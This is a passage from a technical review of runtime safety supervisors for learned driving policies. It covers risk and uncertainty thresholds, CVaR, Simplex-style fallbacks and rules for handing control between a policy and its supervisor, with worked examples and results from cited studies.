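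Deshpande and colleagues set the limit as a percentage of the best action's value. This works for positive values. At 90%, a best value of 10 admits every action valued at 9 or more. But if safety rewards are all penalties, the values are negative, and 90% of −0.30 is −0.27, which is higher than even the best action's value. The set is not empty only because a separate clause always admits the best action. A setting of 130% would accept the first two actions in the table, but the tolerance would then grow with the best action's crash probability. If that probability were 0.01, actions up to 0.013 would be admitted, and if it were 0.60, actions up to 0.78.

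The accepted set can also be empty because different road users rule out different actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) restricts a policy to actions that are safe enough, and according to Bernhard and colleagues it calculates safety separately for each road user. A pedestrian ahead might rule out everything except hard braking, while a lorry close behind rules out hard braking. The car could respond safely to either one alone, but no action is safe for both. When no action is accepted, the 2019 method brakes hard, which is always safe in the paper's scenario but would not be safe in front of the lorry.

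*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* concedes that the choice of an absolute limit may be somewhat arbitrary. If the estimate covers a whole crossing, a limit of 0.01 still permits up to one crash in 100 crossings. A much lower limit would suit public roads better, but it would more often leave no acceptable action and would require much more accurate estimates.

### Li and Czarnecki's results

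The three agents from 2018 were each trained for up to 30 hours. The agent with a single weighted reward collided in 32.9% of its test episodes. Ranking the objectives instead reduced this to 10.9%. The third agent also ranked its objectives, but it learned a separate safety value for each of up to 32 nearby vehicles and used the lowest as the safety value of each action, which reduced the rate to 3.6%. Failures to give way fell from 8.5% to about 1% with both agents that ranked their objectives.

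The comparison may overstate the advantage of the ranked agents. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights for the single reward and got no significantly better result, but they acknowledge that good weights might exist. All three rates are far too high by today's standards, and the results are mainly of interest as an early test of the method.

The safety values can't serve as crash probabilities, because the agent receives the same penalty for a collision as for a time-to-collision that is under 3 seconds and falling. A close approach that ends harmlessly can therefore be penalized as much as a crash, or more if it lasts several steps. The early penalty helps the agent learn to keep its distance, but it also means that the safety limit, which was −0.2 in training and then tuned by hand, does not correspond to a 20% chance of crashing. A supervisor that needs a limit on crash probability would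 have to use a separate estimate, learned from crashes alone.

The relative limit also means that the best agent's 36 collisions per 1,000 episodes all followed actions that its rule had accepted. The published rates don't show how many of these collisions were already unavoidable when the agent chose, and how many happened because it chose an unsafe action when a safe one was available. Recording an absolute limit alongside the relative one would have helped to separate the two cases.

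### Limits on uncertainty

A policy may also lack an acceptable action because its estimates are too uncertain to rely on. The Ensemble Quantile Networks of Hoel and colleagues, published in 2021, use ten neural networks, each of which learns from a different random selection of the training experience. Each network estimates the whole distribution of an action's possible returns, instead of only the average. The method then calculates two variances for the action that the policy recommends:

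- The outcome variance, which reflects chance in the traffic, measures the spread of returns after averaging the ten distributions.
- The disagreement variance, which reflects gaps in training, measures how much the ten average returns differ from one another.

The policy keeps control if the outcome variance is below a limit σₐ² and the disagreement variance is below a limit σₑ². Otherwise a backup policy chooses the action. The test simulation has a 12 m lorry approaching a junction with blocked views. It must give way to crossing cars, which ignore it. Crossing earns 10 points and a collision loses 10. The results in dense traffic, averaged over five trained versions with 1,000 test crossings each, were:

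| Limits | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| σₐ = 3 | 0.6% | 33.8 s |
| σₐ = 2 | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| σₐ = 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| σₐ = 1 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| σₐ = 1.5 and σₑ = 1 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Using only the outcome limit to eliminate the collisions more than doubled the crossing time. Adding a limit on disagreement also eliminated them, with a crossing time of 48.9 seconds, probably because some of the remaining collisions happened in situations that were rare in training. In another test, crossing cars drove at up to 25 m/s, although none had exceeded 15 m/s in training. A strict limit on disagreement prevented most of the additional collisions, but in more runs the lorry was still waiting when time ran out.

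These limits are hard to interpret as risks. Ignoring discounting and smaller penalties, an action with crash probability p has an outcome variance of 400p(1 − p). Setting σₐ to 2 therefore rejects actions with a crash probability between about 1% and 99%. An action that is certain to end in a crash has zero variance, so it passes. If every action were certain to end in a crash and all ten networks predicted this, the method would classify the decision as confident and leave the policy in control. A supervisor therefore has to limit the estimated risk as well as the uncertainty.

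The method also checks only the recommended action. If "go" fails the test, "stop" might still pass, so a failure doesn't prove that the policy has no acceptable action. A supervisor would have to check every action on the list to establish that.

The backup policy stops the lorry only if it can do so before the junction while braking at no more than 3 m/s². Otherwise it repeats the learned policy's action, even though the method has just rated that action as too uncertain. At 15 m/s the lorry needs 37.5 m to stop, so an alarm closer to the junction than that has no effect. The learned policy chooses an action once a second, and the lorry travels 15 m in that time, so the last useful alarm may come as early as 52.5 m before the junction. In these tests, the backup improved safety only when an alarm came early enough for the lorry to stop.

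Hoel and colleagues chose this rule because a lorry that always stopped could end up standing in the junction and cause more collisions. The rule is sensible for testing whether the variances are informative, but it provides no response to an alarm that comes late. They expect that a real vehicle would need a separate safety layer underneath, and that their method could reduce how often that layer has to intervene.

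### Judging an action by its worst outcomes

Instead of rejecting actions above a limit, a policy can give more weight to bad outcomes when it compares them. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(τ) dτ

Here F⁻¹(τ) is the return below which a fraction τ of the outcomes lie. With α = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and smaller values make the policy more cautious. Suppose that going now earns 10 points with probability 95% and otherwise ends in a crash that loses 10, while waiting always earns 8. Going has the higher average, 9 points. With α = 0.25, only the worst quarter of the outcomes counts. For going, that quarter consists of the 5% that crash and another 20% that succeed. Their average is 6 points, less than the 8 for waiting, so the policy waits.

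Bernhard and colleagues applied this rule with α = 0.7 to four turning manoeuvres among passive and aggressive drivers. Collisions fell from 1.68% to 0.70%, while the average crossing time rose from 5.16 to 6.19 seconds. Nearly all the delay came from one manoeuvre, a right turn into a line of cars, which took 10.8 seconds instead of 7.0 but no longer produced any collisions. In one episode they examined, both versions began by braking. After 1.2 seconds, the ordinary policy accelerated at 5 m/s² and crashed, while the cautious one accelerated at 2 m/s² and got through.

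Bernhard and colleagues trained the policy to maximise the average return and applied CVaR only afterwards, so that a vehicle could adjust its caution to the traffic. Hoel and colleagues object that this can lead to arbitrary decisions. The returns are learned for a vehicle that keeps maximising the average, so a more cautious vehicle may avoid a good first step because of a later gamble that it would now refuse. In their small counterexample, the adjusted policy earns 0 points, while a consistently cautious one would be certain to earn 1. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency, but collisions still fell in their simulations. The objection is still a reason to retrain for each level of caution, as Hoel and colleagues do. In their sparse-traffic test, training with α = 0.5 reduced collisions from 10.8% to 0.1% and lengthened the average crossing from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds.

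CVaR ranks the actions but does not determine whether any of them is acceptable. When all of them are bad, it may not rank them either. With α = 0.25 and the crash probabilities of 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60 used above, the worst quarter of outcomes contains only crashes for all four actions. If every crash has the same penalty, hard braking and accelerating receive the same score. Designers can detect such a situation by setting an absolute limit on CVaR, but they need another measure to choose the action.

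Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, combine CVaR with disagreement among five networks. They argue against using a limit to trigger a switch to a backup, because such limits depend on the scenario and on values chosen by hand. One of the methods they tested for comparison switches to a learned recovery policy when the estimated risk is too high. It got stuck in 42.0% of ordinary episodes, and another 15.0% ended in a collision or other violation. Their own method got stuck in about 3% and had a violation in about 5%. The comparison shows that a poorly chosen trigger can leave a car stuck, but one method with one setting isn't enough to show that every trigger will.

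In their alternative, a safety filter changes the policy's steering and acceleration as little as possible to keep a required distance. The filter loosens when uncertainty is low and tightens when it is high. This avoids a sudden switch. A version with a fixed filter got stuck in more than 80% of episodes. However, the adjustable filter is also loosest when the policy is confident but wrong. The filter can also have no acceptable action, because sometimes no steering or braking within the car's physical limits satisfies it. Li and colleagues leave this case to future work.

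### Taking the action with the least predicted risk

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, do use an absolute limit and specify what happens when nothing passes. A predictor estimates, for each action, the probability ρ of a safety violation in the near future. Several networks also estimate the action's value, and the method combines the highest estimate Q⁺ with the lowest estimate Q⁻:

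Q = (1 − ρ)Q⁺ + ρQ⁻

The pessimistic estimate gets more weight for riskier actions. The program takes the action with the highest combined value among those whose ρ is at most a set limit (0.25 in the tests). If no action is within the limit, it ignores value and takes the action with the lowest ρ, which in the four-action example would be hard braking.

This is better than letting comfort or speed decide among dangerous actions, and it ensures that the program always has an action to take. But that action may not be safe, and hard braking in the example still has a 30% chance of ending in a crash. Liu and colleagues prove that their method replaces unsafe choices with sufficiently safe ones, assuming at least one action is below the limit. The proof therefore doesn't cover the situation in which a supervisor would be needed.

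Even when an action passes, its true risk may exceed the limit by as much as the prediction error. Under the paper's statistical bound, estimating one such probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 independent samples, and estimating it to within 0.001 takes 100 times as many. Enforcing a crash limit of 0.01 or less therefore takes far more data than enforcing the paper's limit of 0.25.

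The lowest estimate also tends to be too low, because the rule favors actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. If all four actions had a true crash probability of 0.30, and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate would average about 0.20. A short horizon adds another bias, because keeping speed may be safe for the next second but use up the distance needed to stop.

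The tests involved simulated insulin dosing and robot navigation, not driving. In an analysis of the insulin controller, the predicted risk was above the limit in 47.6% of steps. Since the program may exceed the limit only when no action meets it, nearly half of the doses appear to have come from the emergency rule. The controller also had hard-coded rules that withheld insulin when glucose was clearly too low or falling. Liu and colleagues thus did not rely only on choosing the least risky action, and a car should also have other safeguards.

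A supervisor may have better options than the policy, because "no acceptable action" refers only to the actions on the policy's list. For instance, the lorry's policy could brake at no more than 3 m/s² until it had passed the stop line, while a supervisor could brake fully from the start. Stopping from 15 m/s takes 37.5 m at 3 m/s², but only 14 m at 8 m/s². The least risky action on the list can therefore be much more dangerous than an available fallback manoeuvre.

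### Who should have control

The policy either has an acceptable action or has none, and the safety areas either overlap or don't. These two conditions produce four cases:

| | No overlap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable action** | The policy drives | The supervisor drives, but may let through an action at least as safe as its fallback |
| **No acceptable action** | The supervisor takes over while there is still room | The supervisor drives and uses its strongest suitable fallback |

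With an acceptable action and no overlap, an intervention would only cause delay and might surprise the traffic behind.

A policy that has no acceptable action on a clear road should hand over to the supervisor at once. A limit on risk or uncertainty is most useful here because the supervisor still has the whole safety margin and may need only gentle braking. Waiting for the safety areas to overlap would use up that margin. The alarm may be false, particularly if it comes from unfamiliar traffic instead of a high estimated risk, but slowing down early usually does little harm. Repeating the policy's action, as the lorry's backup does close to the junction, would leave the policy in control when it is least reliable.

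An overlap is harder to judge when the policy still appears to have an acceptable action. Another driver may have cut in, and the policy may already be braking correctly. But the policy's estimates are unreliable here if training ended every episode at the first overlap. The supervisor should therefore take control, but it can let the policy's action through if the supervisor's own check shows that the action is at least as safe as the fallback. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* uses a related idea to avoid unnecessary interventions. Its safeguard simulates how the current policy would continue, activates when it detects an urgent threat, and searches for safer actions.

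When the areas overlap and no action is acceptable, the supervisor has to act immediately. The crash may already be unavoidable, in which case the supervisor can at best reduce the impact speed.

The 2018 proposal by Tram and colleagues leaves out the two mixed cases. Using both triggers covers them but leads to more interventions. If the areas overlap in 10 of 1,000 crossings and the policy has no acceptable action in 20, with both happening in 6, the supervisor takes over in 24. The overlap trigger is still necessary because a policy that is confident and wrong will always report an acceptable action, so its own estimates would not call the supervisor before the areas touch.

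## Handing control to the supervisor and back

Once a supervisor has detected an overlap or found that the policy has no acceptable actions, it has to take control in time, carry out a manoeuvre that works and eventually give control back. Most designs descend from the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it is running. Simplex pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple, verified one. Tsai and Hariri (2026) summarise the switching rule in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, where they say that the simple controller takes over when something threatens safety.

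In a car, the learned policy is the unverified controller, and the supervisor contains the switching rule and the verified fallback. The proof has to cover the fallback manoeuvre and the switching rule, but not the neural network. The switching rule deserves at least as much care as the fallback, because even a flawless fallback fails if it starts too late.

### Switching while the fallback can still work

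*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the inevitable failure set as the states from which no available control can prevent failure. A car that travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² enters this set when a stationary obstacle is less than 10 m ahead and there is no room to steer around it. A supervisor that detects the danger after that point can only make the crash less severe.

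Their review gives the switching rule in a general form. If V measures how much room is left, the policy drives while V ≥ δ, and the backup drives otherwise. For a stationary obstacle, a suitable measure is

V = g − v²/(2b)

where g is the gap, v the speed and b the braking rate, so V is the gap minus the stopping distance. The buffer δ is necessary because the supervisor checks only at intervals. Suppose the policy may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² between checks. In 0.1 seconds the car in the example covers 1.01 m and its stopping distance grows by 0.40 m, so the buffer must be at least 1.41 m. With one check a second, it must be 15.4 m.

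A supervisor needs less room if it checks the proposed action instead of assuming the worst one. Before each step, it predicts where the action would take the car and tests whether the fallback would still work from there. Suppose the obstacle is 11.5 m ahead and the policy proposes keeping the same speed for another 0.1 seconds. The supervisor accepts because that would leave 10.5 m, which is enough to stop. At the next step, the same action would leave 9.5 m, which is too little to stop, so the supervisor rejects it and brakes, and the car stops half a metre from the obstacle. A check that only looked for a crash during the next step would have let the car continue until it was within a metre of the obstacle.

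Repeating this check keeps a safe manoeuvre available for the whole trip. The car sets off with a fallback available, and every action the supervisor accepts leaves one available at the next step. If the supervisor rejects an action, it uses the fallback it confirmed one step earlier. The argument holds however bad the policy is, but it requires a correct prediction of the next step and a fallback that is safe against whatever other road users may do while the car carries it out.

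Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a safety shield which requires that, after each executed step, the robot can still perform a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance. They tested the shield on simulated object-handling tasks, with 600 episodes per configuration. The unprotected policy collided in 18% of episodes. A simple geometric check one step ahead reduced this to 11%, and the full shield to 4%. The full shield also checks joint limits, balance and other constraints, so the braking check accounts for only part of the improvement.

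A car can also run out of room to stop without getting any closer to the obstacle. At 20 m/s, a car needs 25 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², but 68 m on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3. With 40 m of clear road, it is safe on dry asphalt but enters the inevitable failure set as soon as it reaches ice. Another car emerging from a blind corner can have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues note that a supervisor may have to intervene before such a change if the car is already close to the limit for the new conditions. They also describe planners that prepare for two outcomes at once. At a crossroads, such a planner begins with a manoeuvre that works whether another driver gives way or turns across the car's path, and it commits to going or stopping only when that driver's intention is clear.

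### A trigger that comes too late

Suppose two cars drive at 20 m/s, one behind the other, each with a 3 m margin around it. Their safety areas touch when the gap shrinks to 6 m. At that moment, the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The supervisor in the rear car, the ego vehicle, brakes equally hard, but only after a 0.5-second delay for detection, computation and brake response.

| Time after the trigger | Gap | Front car's speed | Ego vehicle's speed |
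|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6 m | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 5 m | 16 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 3 m | 12 m/s | 16 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 1 m | 8 m/s | 12 m/s |
| 1.75 s | 0 m | 6 m/s | 10 m/s |

Once both cars are braking, the ego vehicle stays 4 m/s faster than the front car, so the gap after t seconds is 7 − 4t metres. The cars collide after 1.75 seconds at a relative speed of 4 m/s, even though the supervisor detected the overlap and braked as designed.

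If both cars brake equally hard, the gap must exceed the distance the ego vehicle covers before its brakes act. At 20 m/s with a 0.5-second delay, that distance is 10 m, which is also the RSS distance if the rear car does not accelerate during its response time. With a gap of 12 m at the trigger, the cars would stop 2 m apart. A gap of 6 m would be enough only if the delay were less than 0.3 seconds, and at 30 m/s the original delay would require more than 15 m. When the trigger comes too late for braking to prevent a collision, a better fallback can help only if the next lane is free. Otherwise, the designer has to enlarge the safety area or shorten the delay.

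### Intervening only when the policy needs it

Larger areas produce more handovers, many of them unnecessary because the policy would have coped. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tries to avoid these by comparing the policy with the alternatives. The safeguard estimates Q for continuing with the policy and for other actions, and takes over when

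Q(best alternative) − Q(policy) > c

where c is a threshold, and only if the gap to the car in front is also shorter than the RSS distance.

The threshold corresponds to a crash risk that depends on how soon the crash would happen. Driving safely earns 5 points for every step of 0.75 seconds, and nothing after a collision. Over the 12 steps that the safeguard simulates, with a discount factor of 0.95, a safe run is worth about 46 points. If the alternative is certain to be safe, then with a threshold of 1 point, the safeguard takes over when the policy's chance of an immediate crash exceeds about 2%. A crash in the last of the 12 steps would lose only 2.8 points, so its probability would have to exceed 35%.

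The tests covered two driving policies in deliberately aggressive motorway traffic, with 15,000 runs of 30 seconds for each combination. The fixed trigger was the RSS distance for the fallback that could only brake, and a rule based on reachable sets for the fallback that could also change lanes.

| Policy and fallback | Collisions, fixed trigger | Collisions, adaptive trigger | Interventions per 1,000 km, fixed | Interventions per 1,000 km, adaptive |
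|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following policy, braking only | 61 | 54 | 92.6 | 58.3 |
| Car-following policy, braking and lane changes | 66 | 43 | 96.3 | 51.0 |
| Human-like policy, braking and lane changes | 106 | 78 | 167.7 | 80.5 |

The reduction in interventions is large and consistent. The difference between 61 and 54 collisions could be due to chance, but the other two differences are more convincing. The adaptive safeguard also chooses its avoidance manoeuvres differently, so the trigger alone may not explain the improvement. Neither kind of safeguard eliminated collisions, partly because simulated drivers sometimes cut in and then braked hard.

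The adaptive trigger, like a relative limit on risk, leaves the policy in control if every action is equally dangerous. It also does not test whether the fallback can still succeed. It could reduce unnecessary interventions while there is ample room, but a separate check on stopping distance should be able to override it.

### Trying another behaviour before stopping

When a supervisor rejects an action, it can check whether a different manoeuvre is safe before it resorts to braking. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) builds this into arbitration graphs, which combine simple behaviours such as following the lane, changing lanes and parking. Each behaviour has one condition for starting and another for continuing. A component called an arbitrator ranks the behaviours that apply in the current situation, for example by priority or cost. It takes a command from the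 top-ranked behaviour and passes it to a separate verifier. If the command fails verification, the arbitrator tries the next behaviour.

In the driving version, every behaviour must supply a planned path, which carries out the manoeuvre, and a fail-safe path, which escapes from it. The verifier checks that the planned path respects traffic rules and the car's physical limits. It then rejects the behaviour if the fail-safe path overlaps the reachable sets of other road users. Because only the fail-safe path has to avoid every possible movement of other road users, the car can start manoeuvres that would be impossible if the whole planned path had to avoid them too.

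Spieker and colleagues demonstrate the method with a lane change. They deliberately made the condition for starting it too optimistic, so that the ego vehicle would try to move into the left lane just ahead of a fast car. Without the verifier, the ego vehicle started the lane change after 1.9 seconds and collided at 5.3 seconds. With the verifier, the fail-safe path overlapped the other car's possible positions, so the arbitrator rejected the lane change and selected lane following. The ego vehicle slowed down and changed lanes only after the other car had passed. The demonstration is clear, but it uses a hand-made scenario in a simulator and doesn't estimate how often the method would fail in ordinary traffic.

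If every normal behaviour fails, the graph has three more layers. The car can continue its last planned manoeuvre, which bridges a fault lasting a single time step. If that path is no longer safe, it can follow the fail-safe path. The last layer is an emergency stop, used when the assumptions behind the fail-safe path are wrong. The emergency stop skips the verifier, since the car needs some command even when none passes. Spieker and colleagues therefore want it to be simple and deterministic, and to work without knowledge of the surroundings. This makes the software dependable, but without that knowledge it can stop the car in front of a lorry.

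### SafetyNet and the watchdog controller

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, tested a similar arrangement on public roads. At Woven Planet, a Toyota company, they trained a neural network on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. It learned to imitate the drivers rather than to collect rewards. At each planning step it proposes a path with speeds, and a rule-based layer applies these checks:

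- **Physical feasibility:** acceleration, curvature, sideways acceleration, and the rates at which acceleration and steering change must stay within limits measured on a real vehicle, or within stricter limits for comfort.
- **Legality:** the path must not run a red light or a stop sign, violate another road user's right of way, or leave the drivable surface.
- **Collision:** the ego vehicle must not overlap the predicted position of any other road user at any point on the path. Distance, time-to-collision and the time gap to the vehicle ahead must also stay above their limits.

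If the path passes every check, the car follows it. Otherwise the layer generates alternatives that keep to the lane. Some hold a speed, some hold a distance, and some make an emergency stop. It applies the same checks to these and picks the one that passes and is closest to the network's original path. This keeps the correction small but does not favour the safest alternative. Vitelli and colleagues give no rule for when every alternative fails.

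The network was tested with and without the fallback layer on 80 hours of recorded driving not used in training. In the simulation, other road users could adjust their speed to avoid a collision but kept to their recorded paths.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
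| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

Passive driving means falling behind the recorded human driver while travelling more than 5 m/s slower. Vitelli and colleagues regard the increase in passive driving as a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions. Uncomfortable braking fell sharply, so the fallback layer did not reduce collisions by braking hard.

A "collision" here means coming within 5 cm of another road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road, so some of the 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles would not have been crashes. But one every 217 miles is still far too many. The layer kept collisions low even when the network had trained on less than 50 hours of driving. The figures support the claim that a rule-based layer can catch most of a poor planner's mistakes in simulation. They don't support Vitelli and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the layer makes immature planners safe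 to deploy.

The layer stepped in because the network often cut corners and treated long vehicles, such as buses, as if they were the size of cars. Near traffic lights, the network also sometimes failed to give way to oncoming traffic. Simple geometric or legal rules can detect all of these errors.

In the reported failure, the network drove the ego vehicle close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic, which the layer allowed because it set no minimum distance from lane boundaries. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback path could not keep a comfortable distance from it. Each path had passed the checks when the layer accepted it, but the checks used a prediction of the other vehicle that did not fully allow for error. The layer might have rejected the earlier path if it had checked whether a good fallback would remain after an unexpected change of speed.

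SafetyNet drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer had control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The test shows that the learned policy and the fallback layer can work together in dense traffic, but it is too short to confirm the simulated collision rate of 4.6 per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a 150-mile test would have about 0.7 collisions on average, and roughly half of such tests would have none.

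Genin, Dietrich and colleagues (2023) focus more on proof in *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*. Their fallback, which they call a watchdog, comes from earlier work on preventing collisions between aircraft, and they verified it formally, by mathematical proof. The main planner minimises a single cost that combines jerk, progress and distance from obstacles, and it sometimes gives up safety margin for the other goals. The watchdog intervenes only in critical states, where just a few of the possible actions still guarantee that the car can avoid collisions later. It therefore takes over before the car enters the inevitable failure set and leaves the planner in control otherwise. The planner can keep learning because the proof does not depend on it.

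Genin and colleagues tested the watchdog in simulations and on a one-fifth-scale vehicle. The proof rules out collisions as long as the uncertainty in the motion of the car and of moving obstacles stays within the assumed bounds. In demanding simulations, the watchdog significantly reduced collisions, which is a weaker result than ruling them out. The proof covers a mathematical model, which a simulator or vehicle may not match exactly.

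### Stop, reverse, replan or call a person

Braking is the usual fallback, but it can leave a car stuck behind a parked lorry. In 2026 several groups proposed sequences of fallbacks that also get the vehicle moving again. The robot controller of Zhong and colleagues has four fallbacks, which it tries in order. If no candidate action passes the shield, the robot makes its safe stop. It then replays its recent movements in reverse, back to the last state that had an acceptable action. If that doesn't help, it searches again with more candidates and a shorter horizon, and as a last resort it calls a human operator.

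Only the safe stop has a proof. Engineers verify it in advance for every state in which the robot is supposed to operate, assuming that the model of the robot is conservative enough and that the sensors correctly identify free space. Zhong and colleagues list conditions that would violate these assumptions, including a transparent obstacle, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, and a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. Reversing assumes that the space behind is still empty, which is reasonable for a robot arm but not for a car in traffic. The last fallback, handing control to an operator, assumes that the operator is available, has a working connection and understands the situation quickly.

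*AutoAgent0* (2026) applies a similar idea to simulated driving. A rule-based verifier scores the paths proposed by a learned driving policy. If none scores high enough, a vision-language model, which interprets camera images and text, picks one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing, driving around an obstacle or making a three-point turn. The program generates paths for that manoeuvre and sends them to the same verifier. If they all fail, the model receives the reasons and can choose again, up to three calls in total. After that the car brakes, which does not require the verifier's approval.

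Passing the verifier is also a weaker guarantee than the word suggests. The score is

C × D × P × (5T + 5E + 2L)/12

where C, D and P can each veto a path, for a predicted collision, for leaving the road and for getting too close to a pedestrian in time. T is 1 if the time-to-collision is long enough and 0 otherwise, E measures progress from 0 to 1, and L is 1 if the car ends up close to the centre of a lane. The limit is 0.43. A path that fails the time-to-collision test because of another vehicle can still score 7/12, or 0.58, and pass. The main version checks the road boundary only at the end of the path, and it looks for collisions with vehicles over 1.5 seconds or the time needed to stop plus half a second, whichever is longer.

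The tests on 200 simulated routes show what each part contributes. Success means completing the route without a collision or other serious infraction.

| Configuration | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With verifier, braking as the only fallback | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With improved detection of objects as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With the 15 recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

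Adding the manoeuvres raised the success rate by more than nine percentage points but almost tripled the number of collisions. A car avoids most collisions by staying stationary, but to drive around an obstacle it has to enter space that others may be using. Which configuration is better depends on how many completed trips justify one more collision. For a supervisor whose purpose is safety, the version that brakes is the better starting point, with more ambitious manoeuvres only when the car is stationary and in no immediate danger.

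A stricter verifier creates the opposite problem. On a smaller set of 34 routes, raising the limit from 0.43 to 0.84 eliminated collisions but increased the number of routes that ran out of time from two to 12. This may have happened because a plan to wait makes no progress, so the formula gives it at most 0.58 and it fails the stricter limit however safe it is.

The vision-language model is also slow. It took a median of 4.2 seconds to make a recovery decision, and the simulator was paused during that time. A real car at 10 m/s would travel 42 m before the decision arrived. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results therefore do not demonstrate protection during such a delay, and that a real vehicle would need independent, lower-level safety control. Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem by separating the safety shield from the learned model that ranks candidate actions. The model takes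 about 590 milliseconds to rank them on the robot's own computer, while the shield takes 14 milliseconds and does not wait for the ranking.

The fallbacks in these designs differ in how much the supervisor knows about them before it uses them:

| Fallback | What is checked | What is only assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe stop (Zhong and colleagues) | Stopping from every permitted state, in advance | An accurate robot model and correct sensing of free space |
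| Emergency stop (Spieker and colleagues) and last-resort braking (*AutoAgent0*) | Nothing at the moment of use | That stopping here is safer than continuing |
| Replaying recent movements in reverse (Zhong and colleagues) | The old state once had an acceptable action | That the space behind is still free |
| Reversing or driving around (*AutoAgent0*) | The new path, by the scoring rule | Correct detection and a safe path beyond the checked time |
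| Searching again (Zhong and colleagues) | Each new candidate, by the shield | That an acceptable candidate exists |
| Calling a person (Zhong and colleagues) | Nothing | That someone answers in time and makes a good decision |

A fallback can also keep the car safe but let its trip fail. Tsai and Hariri simulated a planner with faults that made it skip required checkpoints, enter restricted zones or run out of its travel budget. A Simplex supervisor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and 44% of runs succeeded, no more than without it. Their own monitor predicts whether the car could still complete its trip after each command. If it could not, the monitor slows the car and keeps it in lane. This raised the success rate to 73%. Such a monitor is useful for a delivery vehicle, but a designer should keep its checks separate from the collision checks so that a missed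 checkpoint never causes emergency braking.

The supervisor needs the authority to overrule the policy, whichever fallback it chooses. *AutoAgent0* compares itself with several other safety monitors, including one based on RSS, but lets those monitors replace the policy's path only if their proposal also scores higher. In one scene with animals crossing the road, the RSS monitor proposed braking, but the policy's path scored higher and the car drove on. It braked later and still collided. The monitors' low success rates are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform in full control. Zhong and colleagues explain that a safety rule should not be part of the score, because a badly calibrated model can still rank a dangerous action first, however large the penalty for a collision. A separate test excludes the action altogether.

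### Giving control back

Returning control is another handover, and it can be badly timed too. The policy may be about to repeat the action that caused the intervention, or it may receive the car in a situation that it never met in training. Four conditions follow from the way the supervisor took over:

- The safety areas no longer overlap, since the policy may not have trained inside an overlap.
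- The policy has an acceptable action under an absolute limit, not just a relative one.
- The fallback would still work after that action. Without this condition, the policy could take the car straight into the inevitable failure set.
- The fallback manoeuvre has reached a point where the supervisor can interrupt it. A car halfway through a reverse turn may be safer if it finishes.

Existing designs apply only some of these. SafetyNet returns control at the first planning step where the network's path passes every check. The change is usually small because the fallback path is the acceptable one closest to the network's own. *AutoAgent0* normally completes the recovery manoeuvre before checking the policy's proposals again, although a new hazard can interrupt the manoeuvre. It counts a recovery as successful if normal driving continues without trouble for five seconds afterwards, and 67.4%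 of recoveries met that standard.

If both handovers use the same limit, control can switch back and forth rapidly. Suppose the supervisor takes over when the gap to the car ahead falls below 12 m and returns control as soon as it exceeds 12 m. Brief braking opens the gap to 12.1 m, the policy accelerates, the gap closes again, and the car keeps alternating between braking and accelerating. Separate limits prevent this. If the supervisor returns control only at 16 m and the ego vehicle is 2 m/s slower than the car ahead, the supervisor keeps control for at least 2 seconds, and the policy resumes with a gap 4 m above the takeover limit.

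A supervisor can also require several consistent readings before it switches. In *AutoAgent0*'s comparison, a monitor based on the policy's uncertainty takes over after three risky updates in a row and gives control back after five safe ones. The RSS monitor calls for braking at the first unsafe reading and keeps doing so until it has had three safe ones. A supervisor should take over quickly and return control slowly, because a delay before taking over uses up the safety margin. In one test with a pedestrian standing in the lane, the uncertainty warning did not last for three updates, and the car hit the pedestrian. If updates come every 0.2 seconds, waiting for the third adds 0.4 seconds to the supervisor's response. In the example of two cars at 20 m/s, this would increase the required gap from 10 m to 18 m.

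Arbitration graphs use separate conditions for starting and continuing a behaviour. A lane change can start only if there is a suitable gap, but once under way it can continue as long as the target lane stays clear, even if the conditions for starting it no longer hold.

A safety filter softens the handover by adjusting the policy's action instead of replacing it. Zheng and colleagues give the usual condition for the adjusted action:

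B(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) B(present state)

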